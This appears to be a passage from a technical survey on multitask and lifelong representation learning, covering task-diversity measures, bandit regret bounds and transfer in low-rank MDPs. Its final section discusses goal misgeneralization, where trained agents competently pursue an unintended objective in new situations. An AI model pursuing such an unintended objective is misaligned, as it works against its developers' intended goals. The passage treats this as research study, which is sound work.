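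The samplers with the highest diversity did not significantly improve on uniform sampling overall, and sometimes did worse. Repeating a single batch of tasks throughout training worked about as well as drawing new ones. Two samplers with diversity scores near zero performed very differently, which suggests that the score leaves out something important.

Repeating one batch may be less restrictive than it sounds. On miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 training classes, most of the algorithms used batches of 32 tasks. With five classes per task, such a batch contains about 59 of the 64 classes on average. If each class has its own head, as in the argument about ImageNet, the repeated batch has nearly the same span as uniform sampling, and the theorems would predict little difference. On Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters, a batch of this size covers at most 160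 characters, but these could still span a feature space of moderate size. Kumar and colleagues did not measure the span of the heads, so this explanation remains untested.

Miranda and colleagues proposed a different measure, the diversity coefficient, which is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of two randomly chosen tasks. To embed a task, they fit a new final layer on a fixed network and record how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. The first version of the study, *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021), described the diversity of miniImageNet as zero. The fuller version, *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2022), revised this to "low" and reported values for miniImageNet and a similar benchmark of 0.06 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

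One paper used the diversity coefficient, the average distance between task embeddings, to explain why simple transfer learning performs about as well as MAML, an algorithm that trains a network's starting weights so that a few gradient steps suffice for a new task. On miniImageNet, MAML reached 62.4% accuracy, and a network with frozen features and a new head reached 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. However, the coefficient is a poor guide to whether transfer will succeed. Two tasks have similar embeddings when the same weights matter for both, so a low coefficient may partly reflect a shared representation, which transfer requires. Tasks can also be close together and still span the full space, as the heads (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1) do in two dimensions.

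More recent work examines which tasks suit a given target. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared uniform sampling with a scheme that arranged tasks in a tree by similarity and gave every branch equal weight. Performance depended more on how closely the sampled tasks resembled the test tasks than on their diversity. This agrees with the theory for a known target, in which the best source data may come from very few tasks.

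## Tasks that arrive one at a time

The bounds so far depend on which source tasks the learner has, but not on their order. Reordering the rows of A leaves the eigenvalues of AᵀA/T unchanged, and the learner sees every source task before it uses the representation. In lifelong learning, tasks arrive in sequence and the learner must do well on each one before it sees the next. Every task after the first is both a target for the representation learned so far and a source for later tasks.

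Suppose the first 90 tasks depend on inflammation alone and the last 10 on kidney function alone. As a set, these tasks have a ν of 0.1, compared with a maximum of 0.5. But a learner that settles on a representation after ten tasks has seen only inflammation tasks, which have a ν of 0. If it waits until task 91, it will have seen both features, but only nine tasks will be left to benefit. A useful condition for sequences must therefore hold for the early tasks, not just for the whole set. Even if the 100 tasks came in random order, the first ten would include no kidney task 33% of the time.

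### Linear bandits and regret

Much of the theory of sequential transfer is about linear bandits. In each round, the learner chooses an action x, a vector of d numbers, and receives the reward θ·x + noise, where θ is unknown. Actions don't affect later rounds, unlike in a Markov decision process. For example, a task could be treating one disease, where each round is one patient and x lists the adjustments to d drug doses. Regret is the difference in expected reward between the best action and the one the learner took, summed over all rounds. When tasks share a representation B, task j has θ_j = Bα_j.

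Suppose the learner may choose any action of length at most 1, and θ has length 1. If it spends k rounds testing the d coordinate directions equally often, the squared error of its estimate of θ is about d²/k. It then takes the action that looks best. Because a small error in the angle costs only about half its square, each remaining round adds regret of order d²/k. Over n rounds, the total is about

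k + nd²/k,

which is smallest at k = d√n. The regret is then of order d√n. A learner that knows the subspace needs to test only r directions, so its regret is of order r√n.

### Committing after the first tasks

The simplest way to transfer a subspace is to explore all d directions in the first few tasks, estimate the subspace from the fitted vectors, and test only r directions in every later task. Suppose the learner explores fully in the first ten tasks of the sequence of 90 inflammation tasks and 10 kidney tasks. Its second learned direction is then arbitrary, and we assume it is perpendicular to kidney function. The table gives the regret for d = 10, r = 2 and n = 10,000, without constants.

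| Method | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–90 | Tasks 91–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn each task alone | 10,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Know the subspace in advance | 2,000 | 16,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Explore in ten tasks, then commit | 10,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 | 126,000 |

In the last ten tasks, no action in the learned subspace affects the expected reward, so the learner loses the full reward in every round. These losses cancel everything it saved on the previous 80 tasks.

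Qin, Menara and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Stationary Representation Learning in Sequential Linear Bandits*, use a more cautious version that never stops exploring completely. In cycle k, their algorithm explores all directions in L tasks, updates the subspace, and then uses it for kL tasks, so exploration becomes steadily rarer. They assume that the heads in every run of ℓ consecutive tasks have a smallest eigenvalue of at least a constant divided by r, and that L is of order ℓ. As Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Task Diversity*, restate the result, the regret over T tasks is then of order

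Tr√n + dr√(nT),

up to logarithms. The overhead for learning the subspace grows only with √T.

In the example, a run must be at least 91 tasks long to be sure of covering both features. Setting L to 91 would mean learning nearly every task alone. With L = 1, the algorithm explores in tasks 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on up to 78 and 91, which happens to be the first kidney task. If the kidney tasks began one task later, the algorithm would explore in none of them, because its next exploration would be in task 105.

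### Why a bandit learner can miss a new direction

A learner that tests only actions inside its subspace gets no information about the part of θ outside it. Suppose the learned subspace contains inflammation but not kidney function, and a new task has the head (0.8, 0.6). The learner sees the same rewards as it would for a task with the head (0.8, 0). It earns 0.8 per round instead of 1 and can't tell from the rewards that a better action exists.

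Qin and colleagues' algorithm can detect when the whole subspace changes. At the start of each task, it takes some actions perpendicular to the current subspace. If the rewards vary more than noise alone would explain, it discards the subspace and starts again. The number of such actions is proportional to (d − r)/κ², where κ is the sine of the smallest angle between the old and new subspaces. If the new subspace shares even one direction with the old one, κ is 0 and the guarantee fails. The method could treat inflammation and kidney function as two separate one-dimensional subspaces, but with the paper's constants it would use about 1,500 of each task's 10,000 rounds for detection.

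### Exploring at random

Duong and colleagues drop the diversity assumption. Their algorithm, BOSS (Bandit Online Subspace Selection), starts with a long list of equally weighted candidate subspaces, chosen so that every possible subspace is close to at least one of them. When a new task arrives, BOSS explores all d directions with probability p. Otherwise, it picks a candidate with probability proportional to its weight and tests only that candidate's r directions.

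After exploring, the algorithm checks whether each candidate contains its estimate of θ, allowing for estimation error, and roughly halves the weight of those that don't. It never tries to recognize a new direction while exploiting a subspace. Because it chooses exploration tasks at random, an adversary who fixes the task sequence in advance cannot reliably avoid the exploration tasks.

A larger p adds regret by making the learner explore on more tasks, while a smaller p leaves it with a bad subspace for longer. The number of candidates grows exponentially with dr, so it may take about dr halvings to concentrate the weight on good ones. Each halving takes about 1/p tasks, and a task with a bad subspace can add regret of n, so bad subspaces add about ndr/p in total. Exploration and the errors in its estimates together add about Td√(np). The two amounts are equal when p is (r√n/T)^(2/3). Duong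 and colleagues use this value with an extra factor of 2 inside the brackets, capped at 1.

Up to logarithms, the resulting regret is at most of the order of the sum of four terms:

| Term | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Tr√n | learning each task with a known subspace |
| (Tn)^(2/3) · d · r^(1/3) | learning the subspace |
| Td² | estimation error that remains even if exploration fills an entire task |
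| nrd | losing the full reward in about rd tasks |

The theorem requires every task to have the same set of actions, and this set must be an ellipsoid, such as the ball in the example. An ellipsoid lets the learner test every direction, and because its boundary is smooth, a small error in θ lowers the reward only in proportion to the square of that error. A streaming service that recommends songs from a changing catalogue would not meet this condition. The lengths of the vectors θ_j must also lie between two positive constants.

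The algorithm requires n, T and an upper bound on r as inputs. Duong and colleagues show how to run it without knowing T, by restarting with a guess that doubles each time. A larger obstacle is that the full list of candidates is too long to store except in very small problems.

### When the bound beats learning each task alone

Dividing the bound by the regret of separate learning, Td√n, gives

r/d + q^(1/3) + q + d/√n, where q = r√n/T.

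The bound is an improvement only if this sum is below 1, which requires r to be well below d, n to be well above d², and T to be well above r√n. For a given number of tasks, n must therefore lie between d² and (T/r)². If tasks are shorter, d² rounds of overhead per task are too many. If they are longer, learning each task separately already loses little relative to the task's length, while using the wrong subspace can still lose all n rounds.

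With d = 10, r = 2 and n = 10,000, the ratio depends on T as follows, again without constants and logarithms.

| Number of tasks | Bound relative to separate learning |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,300 | about 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 |

For the sequence of 100 tasks, the formula gives p = 1, so BOSS would explore all directions in every task. It would avoid the failure in the last ten tasks, but it would not transfer anything between tasks. With 100,000 tasks, it would explore in about 2.5% of them.

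The known lower bound on regret is of order Tr√n + d√(rnT), even for diverse tasks. With 100,000 tasks, the overhead for learning the subspace is about 450,000 in the lower bound, 630,000 in the bound of Qin and colleagues, and 12.6 million in that of Duong and colleagues. Duong and colleagues speculate that their gap is larger because they don't assume diversity, but nobody has proved that the larger gap is unavoidable without that assumption.

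### Simulations with late directions

Duong and colleagues tested BOSS on 4,000 tasks of 500 rounds each, with d = 10 and r = 3. The first 2,500 tasks used a single direction. A second appeared at task 2,501 and a third at task 3,501. The method of Qin and colleagues, with L = 1, did not explore again until 55 tasks after the second direction appeared and 69 tasks after the third.

A full list of candidates would have had about 11³⁰ entries, so the researchers used 100,000 random subspaces instead. They also ran a version with the true subspace added to the list, which no real learner could do. Both versions had lower regret than separate learning or the method of Qin and colleagues, and the version with the true subspace did best. Ignoring constants, the theoretical bound is about equal to the regret of separate learning at these sizes, so the theorem does not predict this advantage. The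 researchers tuned the settings of every method and averaged over only five runs.

In another simulation, where the tasks were diverse, BOSS and the method of Qin and colleagues had almost identical regret.

### Learning a new feature only when the old ones fail

In supervised learning, a learner can detect a missing feature from the data, because the inputs vary in every direction whatever representation it uses. Balcan, Blum and Vempala proposed an algorithm in 2015 that uses this. For each new task, the algorithm first fits a head on the current features. If the error is too high, it learns the task from the raw inputs and adds the resulting weight vector as a new feature. In the hospital sequence, it would learn tasks 1 and 91 from scratch and reuse features for the other 98.

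Cao, Liu and Vempala (2021), in *Provable Lifelong Learning of Representations*, sharpened the analysis for binary classification without noise. With linear features and tasks in any order, reaching an error of ε on every task takes a total of about

dr^1.5/ε + rT/ε

samples. Learning r tasks separately would take only about dr/ε. The extra factor of √r pays for learning the features more accurately than their own tasks require, since later tasks inherit any errors in them. Cao and colleagues prove that no lifelong learner can do better if it relies on a black-box method for learning single tasks. They also extend the result to nonlinear features, but *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* points out that an assumption behind this extension can fail for networks with one hidden layer.

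### The task-eluder dimension

The algorithm in *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning* allows noise and general classes of representations and heads. For each new task, it freezes the representation and fits a head to a small sample. If the loss is close enough to the noise level, it keeps that head and moves to the next task. Otherwise, it draws a larger sample, stores it, and refits the representation to the stored samples from all the tasks that failed this test.

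The number of failures depends on how often a new task can contradict a representation that fits the stored ones. Let h be the true representation. A task is ε-independent of earlier tasks if there is another representation h′ in H for which

- with suitable heads, the excess risks of h′ on the earlier tasks add up to at most ε, and
- with any head, the excess risk of h′ on the new task is more than ε/2.

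The task-eluder dimension, Ξ, adapts the ordinary eluder dimension from inputs to tasks. It is the length of the longest sequence in which every task is ε-independent of the tasks before it, for the worst-case h.

The definition limits the sum of the earlier risks because, if it limited each one separately, the same task could be repeated forever and count as new every time. A representation with an excess risk of 0.8ε on that task would count as fitting it when it came earlier and as failing when it came again.

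Every failed test adds a task that is ε-independent of the stored ones, so the number of failures is at most of order Ξ, whatever the order of the tasks. Up to logarithms, the total number of samples is of order

(1/ε²) [T·C_F + Ξ²(C_H + Ξ·C_F)].

The first term pays for the small test on each task, and the rest pays for learning the representation.

In linear regression, C_F is about r, C_H is about dr and Ξ is at most of order r·log(1/ε), which gives a total of about

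(rT + dr³)/ε².

Ξ contains a logarithm because a single direction can cause several failures. If early tasks barely depend on kidney function, a rough estimate of that direction is enough for them, but a later task that depends on it more strongly may fail the test. With d = 1,000 and r = 10, learning the representation takes as much data as 100,000 small tests. If separate regression uses the same rate of d/ε² samples per task, sharing would start to save data after about 1,000 tasks.

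The task-eluder dimension Ξ replaces the diversity level ν in this bound. While ν describes the heads the learner receives, Ξ depends on the classes H and F, the loss and the assumed data model. It therefore covers every possible sequence, including one in which a direction appears only in the last task, but the bound must then allow for the sequence with the most surprises.

The test also requires the learner to know the noise level of each task. Otherwise, a high loss could come from noisy answers or from a feature missing from the representation. For linear regression with unknown noise, the paper proves that no test can reliably tell these cases apart with fewer than about √d samples, even when the missing feature explains almost all of the variation. If the learner knows only an upper limit on the noise, it can still aim for a total loss of at most ε above that limit.

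In simulated classification with 50 tasks and d = 10, the algorithm learned or updated its representation about r times for r = 3 and r = 5. For r = 8, it did so an average of 8 times at low and medium noise and 5.3 times at high noise. With a deep network on CIFAR-10 images, it did so an average of 8 times over 50 tasks. But each task was to distinguish one of the dataset's ten classes from five others, so most tasks involved classes the network had already seen.

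### What early commitment is worth

A diversity condition on the order of tasks lets a learner commit to a subspace early because later tasks are unlikely to depend on anything outside it. Without such a condition, a supervised learner needs a large sample whenever a task depends on a direction missing from its representation. A bandit learner must also explore for new directions, even when there are none. If all 100,000 tasks in the earlier example depended on inflammation alone, BOSS would still explore all ten dimensions in about 2,500 tasks.

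## Diversity and coverage in reinforcement learning

Actions in a bandit problem affect only the current reward, but in reinforcement learning they also affect which states the learner visits next, and therefore which inputs it can learn from. Even if the heads of the source tasks span every feature, the learner may learn nothing about a feature that varies only in states it never reaches.

### Transitions with shared features

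A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of K actions, a reward for each state and action, and transition probabilities. The probability P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ does not depend on anything earlier. In a hospital, the state could be a patient's measurements on one day, the action a treatment, and an episode a stay of L days. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected total reward in an episode under that policy.

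In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities of task j have the form

P_j(s′|s, a) = h(s, a)·μ_j(s′).

All tasks share the representation h, which turns a state and an action into r features. The function μ_j gives r weights for each possible next state and serves as the head. The representation may be nonlinear, such as a deep network. One special case is the block MDP, where each observation comes from exactly one of a few hidden states. For instance, a camera image might come from exactly one position on a map, whatever the lighting. In a block MDP, the features are all zero except for a single 1 that marks the hidden state and the action.

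Knowing h makes planning much easier. Let V(s′) be the total reward that the learner expects from state s′ onwards. The average of V after action a in state s is

Σ_s′ P_j(s′|s, a)V(s′) = h(s, a)·w, with w = Σ_s′ V(s′)μ_j(s′).

This is linear in the features for any V. If the rewards are known, the learner can work backwards from the last step and estimate only r weights at each step, even with infinitely many states.

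### When the heads span everything but the data do not

Suppose a hospital stay has two steps. The first action either keeps the patient on the general ward or moves them to intensive care, and the second chooses between two drugs. On the ward, the features h(s, a) are (1, 0) if the drug suits the patient's inflammation and (−1, 0) if it does not. In intensive care, they are (0, 1) if the drug suits the patient's kidney function and (0, −1) if it does not. Each drug suits half the patients. The tasks differ only in their rewards, a case that successor features also address. In task j, the expected reward for the drug is α_j·h(s, a).

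If half the source heads are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), then ν is 0.5, the largest possible value. But if no source policy ever moves a patient to intensive care, the second feature is always 0, and the tasks with head (0, 1) have an expected reward of 0 for both drugs. A representation that is correct on the ward and arbitrary in intensive care then has a source error of zero. If the target head is (0, 1), the best policy moves every patient to intensive care, gives the right drug and gets a reward of 1. A learner with this representation can't tell which drug suits which patient, so its average reward is 0.

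If the source policies instead send 1% of patients to intensive care, a representation with no useful information about kidney function has a source error of 0.005 and a target error of 1, which is 200 times larger. Diversity accounts for a factor of 2 and coverage for a factor of 100, so more source tasks with the same policies would not help.

Covariance dominance is the corresponding coverage condition for regression with fixed input distributions. In reinforcement learning, the learner may be able to improve coverage by acting differently, so many of the conditions concern what some policy could reach.

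### When every task has a simulator

Lu, Huang and Du (2021), in *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP*, avoid the problem of exploration by assuming generative access to every task, which means the learner can put a simulator into any state, try any action and observe the result. They also assume that rewards are linear in the shared features.

Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it samples n state-action pairs from every source task and uses the simulator to estimate each pair's reward plus the value of the next state. It then fits one representation and T weight vectors to these estimates by least squares. For the target task, it freezes the representation and fits r weights per step to m state-action pairs.

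The diversity condition applies Du and colleagues' condition to the weights of the optimal value function at each step. After division by the number of remaining steps, the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/T must be at least a constant divided by r. These weights depend on transitions as well as rewards, so tasks with identical rewards can still be diverse.

Coverage of the target enters through a number that Lu and colleagues call least-activated-feature abundance:

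κ = 1/(smallest eigenvalue of the average of ĥĥᵀ over the target's sampling distribution).

If the second feature is 1 or −1 in 1% of the target samples and 0 in the rest, κ is at least 100. For a linear representation of d inputs, the value of the learned policy falls short of the best by at most the order of

L²√(κr/m + d²r²/(nT) + dr²/n).

The trace argument explains the last two terms. Together they equal the usual source error, (dr + Tr)/(nT), multiplied by r for diversity and by d for coverage. The factor d appears because the source inputs are spread evenly over d basis vectors, so only 1/d of the samples cover each direction.

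When κ is about r, the number of target samples needed grows with r² instead of d²r². For d = 1,000, r² is a million times smaller than d²r². However, the theorem also requires n to be well above d²r² in every source task. By the same analysis, that is enough data to learn each source task alone, so only the target benefits from sharing.

Lu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with 19 positions and many irrelevant inputs. Learning a new task from scratch took about 10,000 samples. With a representation learned from 80 source tasks, with a million samples each, it took about 300. Even with the true representation, the learner needed about 300 samples when κ was about 20 and 1,000 when κ was about 100, so the sampling distribution still mattered.

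The results for nonlinear representations rely on further assumptions about the sampling distribution. The most important is that any two representations that nearly agree on average under this distribution also nearly agree on every input.

### Exploring the source tasks together

Without simulators, the learner has to find the informative states itself. Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm called REFUEL that explores all source tasks jointly and ignores their rewards. It repeats three steps:

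1. Run an exploration policy in every source task, followed by two random actions.
2. Fit h and all the functions μ_j to every transition so far by maximum likelihood.
3. Give each state and action a bonus, which is large if its learned features point in a direction with little data, and choose new policies that maximize the combined bonus across tasks.

The algorithm stops when no policies can collect much more bonus. To reach an average error of ε in the transition probabilities, the number of episodes per source task is at most of order

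(L³r⁴K + L⁵rK² + L⁵r³K)/ε² + (L³r²K² + L⁵K³/r)/(Tε²).

Only the second part of the bound shrinks as tasks are added. With L = 10, r = 10 and K = 4, it makes up about 0.5% of the total even for a single task. The whole bound is about 35 times lower than the earlier single-task bound that Cheng and colleagues use for comparison, but this is already true with one task (T = 1), so the improvement can't come from sharing across tasks. These figures omit logarithmic terms, including the one for the complexity of the function classes, which could change the comparison.

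Transfer requires a span condition on transitions. There must be fixed weights c_j, between 0 and some limit C, such that Σ_j c_jP_j is within ξ of the target's transition probabilities for every state and action. There are also two conditions related to coverage:

- In every source task, some policy reaches every state with at least ρ times the probability density of a uniform distribution.
- For any two models in the class, the largest difference between their predictions at any state and action is at most C_R times the average difference.

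The learned features then fit the target's transitions with an error of at most

ξ′ = ξ + C·C_R·Tε/ρ.

The factor T appears because all the source error could be in one task, and the target could rely on that task alone.

With the representation fixed, a learner that can act in the target uses an optimistic method, which adds a bonus to the estimated value of poorly explored actions. If total rewards are at most 1 and the reward function is not too complex, its average shortfall over m episodes is of order

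Lrξ′ + Lr^1.5/√m.

Cheng and colleagues also cover offline learning, where the learner has m recorded episodes and can't collect more. Here the algorithm subtracts a penalty for uncertainty instead of adding a bonus, which steers it away from actions the data barely cover. Its shortfall is of order L√r·ξ′ + Lr/√m if the learned features vary enough in every direction in the data. Unlike most diversity conditions, this one can be checked in practice, because it involves only the learned features and the data. Without this condition, the bound depends on how well the data cover the states the best policy would visit and the actions it would take.

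When ξ′ is negligible, the offline bound requires L²r² times fewer target episodes than the comparable bound for an unknown representation, or 10,000 times fewer with L = r = 10. But the number of episodes per source task needed to keep ξ′ that small grows like T²m.

### Covering features instead of observations

The limit C_R on the largest error is a strong assumption. If a model is wrong about only one of a million images, its largest error is a million times its average error. In *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022) note that C_R would typically grow with the number of states, and they prove transfer without this assumption.

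They also relax the span condition by letting the weights depend on the next state:

μ_target(s′) = Σ_j c_j(s′)μ_j(s′).

For example, two source buildings could have the same floor plan, one with red walls and the other with blue. The target building has red walls in its west wing and blue in its east wing. No fixed mixture of the two sources matches it, because any mixture that includes both would show blue walls in the west wing too. If the weights can vary between wings, the first source can account for the west wing and the second for the east.

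The penalty for this flexibility is ᾱ, the sum over source tasks of each task's largest absolute weight. It is 1 if the target is a fixed mixture of the sources and 2 for the two-coloured building. If only one source task reaches some state, and the target enters that state 100 times as often, ᾱ is at least 100.

For coverage, Agarwal and colleagues assume that every source task has a policy for which the smallest eigenvalue of the average of hhᵀ is at least ψ at each step. In a block MDP, such a policy visits every hidden state and tries every action there, but it does not have to encounter every image.

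Their algorithm, REPTRANSFER, first finds an exploratory policy for each source task. It then uses simulators of the source tasks for what they call cross-sampling, which in effect puts observations from one task into another task's simulator and records what happens next. It fits h to the pooled samples and uses it in the target with a standard optimistic method. If each reward is at most 1, the regret over m target episodes is at most of order

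ᾱL²r^1.5√m,

which is only ᾱ times the bound for a learner that knows h from the start.

Learning the target task does not require a simulator, but the bound on source queries is large. With L = r = 10, K = 4 and a single source task identical to the target, it exceeds 10¹⁶ queries per target episode, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The span and coverage conditions are enough in an MDP because all states after the first step come from earlier transitions, and the target's transitions are combinations of the source transitions. Cross-sampling can therefore generate the states that the target will reach. The same conditions would not be enough in supervised learning, where the target's inputs may come from a region that no source task covers.

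### Why ordinary interaction can fail

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that these conditions do not guarantee transfer if the learner can only act in the source tasks from start to finish, without resetting a simulator. A simple version of the problem has two hidden rooms, and the agent always stays in the room where it starts. One source task shows red images of the rooms and the other shows blue images. The learner has to choose between two representations:

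| Image | Correct label | Swapped label |
|---|---|---|
| Red, room 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, room 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue, room 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue, room 2 | 2 | 1 |

Both fit the source data perfectly, because how the rooms are numbered makes no difference within one task. No amount of source data can distinguish them, so the learner will choose wrongly at least half the time for one of the two possible truths.

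Now suppose the target shows red and blue images equally often. With the swapped labels, a red image of room 1 has the same features as a blue image of room 2. The images that follow them come from different rooms, but the model must make the same prediction for both. Its average error in total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1, is therefore at least 0.5. A version of this construction shows that any policy that uses only the learned features and the rewards can lose at least 0.5 in value. The result does not rule out recovery by a learner that retrains the representation on the target's images.

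A simulator resolves the ambiguity. If the learner puts a blue image of room 1 into the red task's simulator, the next image is a red image of room 1, so the two images must share a label.

Agarwal and colleagues prove the same regret bound without simulators under a stronger coverage condition, which requires every policy that covers the features to also reach every raw observation and action. They consider this condition too strong for most practical problems. With a million possible images, for example, at least one has a probability of at most one in a million.

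They tested these predictions on a combination lock, where the agent must choose correct actions over 25 steps to earn the full reward. Each method used five source tasks except where noted in the table. The numbers are how many target episodes each method needed to solve the task, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All tasks show the same observations | Each source shows different observations |
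|---|---|---|
| Features from one source task | failed | failed |
| REPTRANSFER without simulators | 8,006 | failed |
| REPTRANSFER with simulators | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| Learning from scratch | 181,450 | 85,000 |

When all tasks had the same observations, the transitions between hidden states differed across source tasks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure of single-source features in this setting to a lack of diversity. If two hidden states have identical transitions in one source task, a representation trained on that task can merge them, even though other tasks would distinguish them. In the last column, the hidden transitions were the same in every task, so the failures there come from incomplete coverage. A single source contained only some of the target's observations. REPTRANSFER without simulators had data on all of them, but never had observations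 from two sources in the same task, so it could not reliably match those that came from the same hidden state. The advantage over learning from scratch is large but imprecisely estimated, since the 181,450 figure has a standard deviation of about 147,600.

### Separate assumptions for span and coverage

*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (March 2025) states the two conditions as separate assumptions. Assumption 3.1 requires the target head to be a weighted sum of the source heads. The weights form a relevance vector, and their absolute values must add up to at most a constant.

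Assumption 3.2 constrains how inputs in the target task depend on the source data. An input depends on a group of earlier inputs if a function's values on that group nearly determine its value at the new input. With n rounds of data per source task, every target input must depend on at least cn/d_E separate groups of source inputs, where c is some constant and d_E is the eluder dimension of the class of value functions, which is based on this notion of dependence.

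The number of groups matters because the fitted model's squared errors on all the source data add up to at most about Tr + C_H. With many groups, at least one must have a small share of this total, and the new input's dependence on that group limits the error on that input. If c is tiny, the bound is useless no matter how well the heads span the target.

The transfer theorem covers only bandits. The paper says the analysis would extend easily to MDPs but leaves this to future work. It includes an MDP experiment in which a network learned to navigate a four-by-four maze from images. The learner improved quickly on three new mazes when its representation came from five or ten source mazes, but its performance did not clearly converge when the representation came from only one.

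The table compares the conditions and guarantees. The last column gives the order of the average shortfall per target episode or round, except for Lu and colleagues, where it gives the order of the final policy's shortfall. Rewards are at most 1 per step, or 1 per episode for Cheng and colleagues.

| Result | What the tasks share | Span condition | Coverage condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
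| Lu and colleagues, linear h | Features for transitions and rewards | Optimal value weights spread evenly over r directions | Simulators for all tasks; κ not too large | L²√(κr/m + d²r²/(nT) + dr²/n) |
| Cheng and colleagues, online | Features for transitions | Target close to a fixed combination of sources | Some policy reaches every state; average error limits largest error | Lrξ′ + Lr^1.5/√m |
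| Agarwal and colleagues, with source simulators | Features for transitions | Combination may vary with the next state | Some policy covers every feature direction | ᾱL²r^1.5/√m |
| Agarwal and colleagues, without simulators | Features for transitions | Combination may vary with the next state | Policies that cover the features also reach every observation | ᾱL²r^1.5/√m |
| *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* | Features for rewards | Target head is a bounded combination of source heads | Each target input depends on many groups of source inputs | √(Td_E(Tr + C_H)/(cn)) + r/√m, bandits only |

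### How diverse tasks can replace sophisticated exploration

Diverse tasks can also improve coverage. In *Sample Efficient Myopic Exploration Through Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) study simple exploration methods such as ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally takes a random one. These methods are inefficient in general because they don't plan ahead to reach unexplored states. The paper proves that these methods can be efficient when an agent trains on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks and shares policies between tasks.

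For example, an agent might have to cross a corridor of 20 rooms. In each room, one of two actions leads to the next room and the other ends the episode. If the only reward is in the last room, an agent that acts at random will find it about once in a million episodes.

Now suppose there are 20 tasks, each with a reward in a different room. The agent soon learns to reach the first room. It can then follow that policy and discover the second room by chance, and so on. If the agent acts randomly 10% of the time, a policy that reaches room 19 will continue to room 20 in at least 1.9% of episodes. If one success is enough to learn each step, the agent learns to reach all 20 rooms in fewer than 700 episodes on average.

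The tasks in the corridor help the agent explore because solving each one brings it close to the reward of the next. Linearly independent heads would not be enough. If every task rewarded a different object in the last room, the heads could span all the features of those objects, but the agent would still have to find the room by chance.

This resembles a curriculum of gradually harder tasks. Automatic curriculum learning selects training tasks as the agent improves, and earlier experiments had shown that it reduces the number of samples needed. In simulated robot control, Xu and colleagues found that a set of tasks that was diverse by their definition matched the tasks this method chose.

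## What a transfer bound implies about an agent's objective

An agent that can reach all 20 rooms of the corridor must still choose which one to head for. During training, the reward determines that choice. In a new task without a reward signal, the choice depends on what the agent has learned to pursue, and a transfer bound gives little information about that.

An agent's objective is the reward function that best explains the outcomes of its behaviour. It may differ from the reward the developers used in training. In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained with correct rewards competently pursues an unintended objective in a new situation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from a capability failure, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

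They make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a path τ through the environment. One is the average, over possible reward functions R, of the probability that an agent pursuing R would take the path:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × (prior probability of R).

The other, p_dev(τ), is the same average over "devices", fixed rules from observations to actions without any goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little intended reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. Langosco and colleagues checked this on constructed paths in a grid. A path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, the same as a path to its new position. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers usually infer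 the objective by moving objects in the environment and watching what the agent does.

### From diverse tasks to the intended objective

Transfer theory suggests a hopeful argument about such agents. The version here is a reconstruction, since none of the works discussed so far states it:

1. The intended reward of every task is a head on the same shared features.
2. The source rewards are diverse.
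3. The intended reward of the new task lies in the class that the source rewards cover.
4. The agent acquires the right head for the new task.
5. Low excess risk means that the agent pursues the intended objective.

If all five hold, the agent pursues the intended objective on tasks it has never seen.

The shared features in premise 1 amount to realizability, with rewards in place of labels. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that agents' own preferences have this form. Brown and Young trained small networks to seek one coloured shape in a maze, then offered them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. A model that adds separate values for colour and shape also fitted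 the choices well. But they built this world from separate colours and shapes, and they note that goals elsewhere may not separate into parts as neatly.

Tasks are easy to miscount when checking premise 2. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. An agent that trains on 100,000 generated levels receives varied inputs because the obstacles differ, but the reward function is the same in every level. If each level counts as a task, the task matrix has 100,000 identical rows and a rank of 1.

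Premise 3 fails when the new reward depends on a feature that no source reward used, as with the drug that the kidneys clear. Designers can sometimes avoid this by choosing source rewards well, so it is at least possible to satisfy the first three premises.

### Where the right head comes from

In the transfer theorems, the learner finds the right head by fitting m labelled target samples. In reinforcement learning the labels are rewards, so a deployed agent that receives no rewards has m = 0, which makes the term r/m infinite. The two-stage procedure also discards the source heads, whereas a deployed agent keeps acting on whatever it learned from them. The bounds therefore don't support premise 4.

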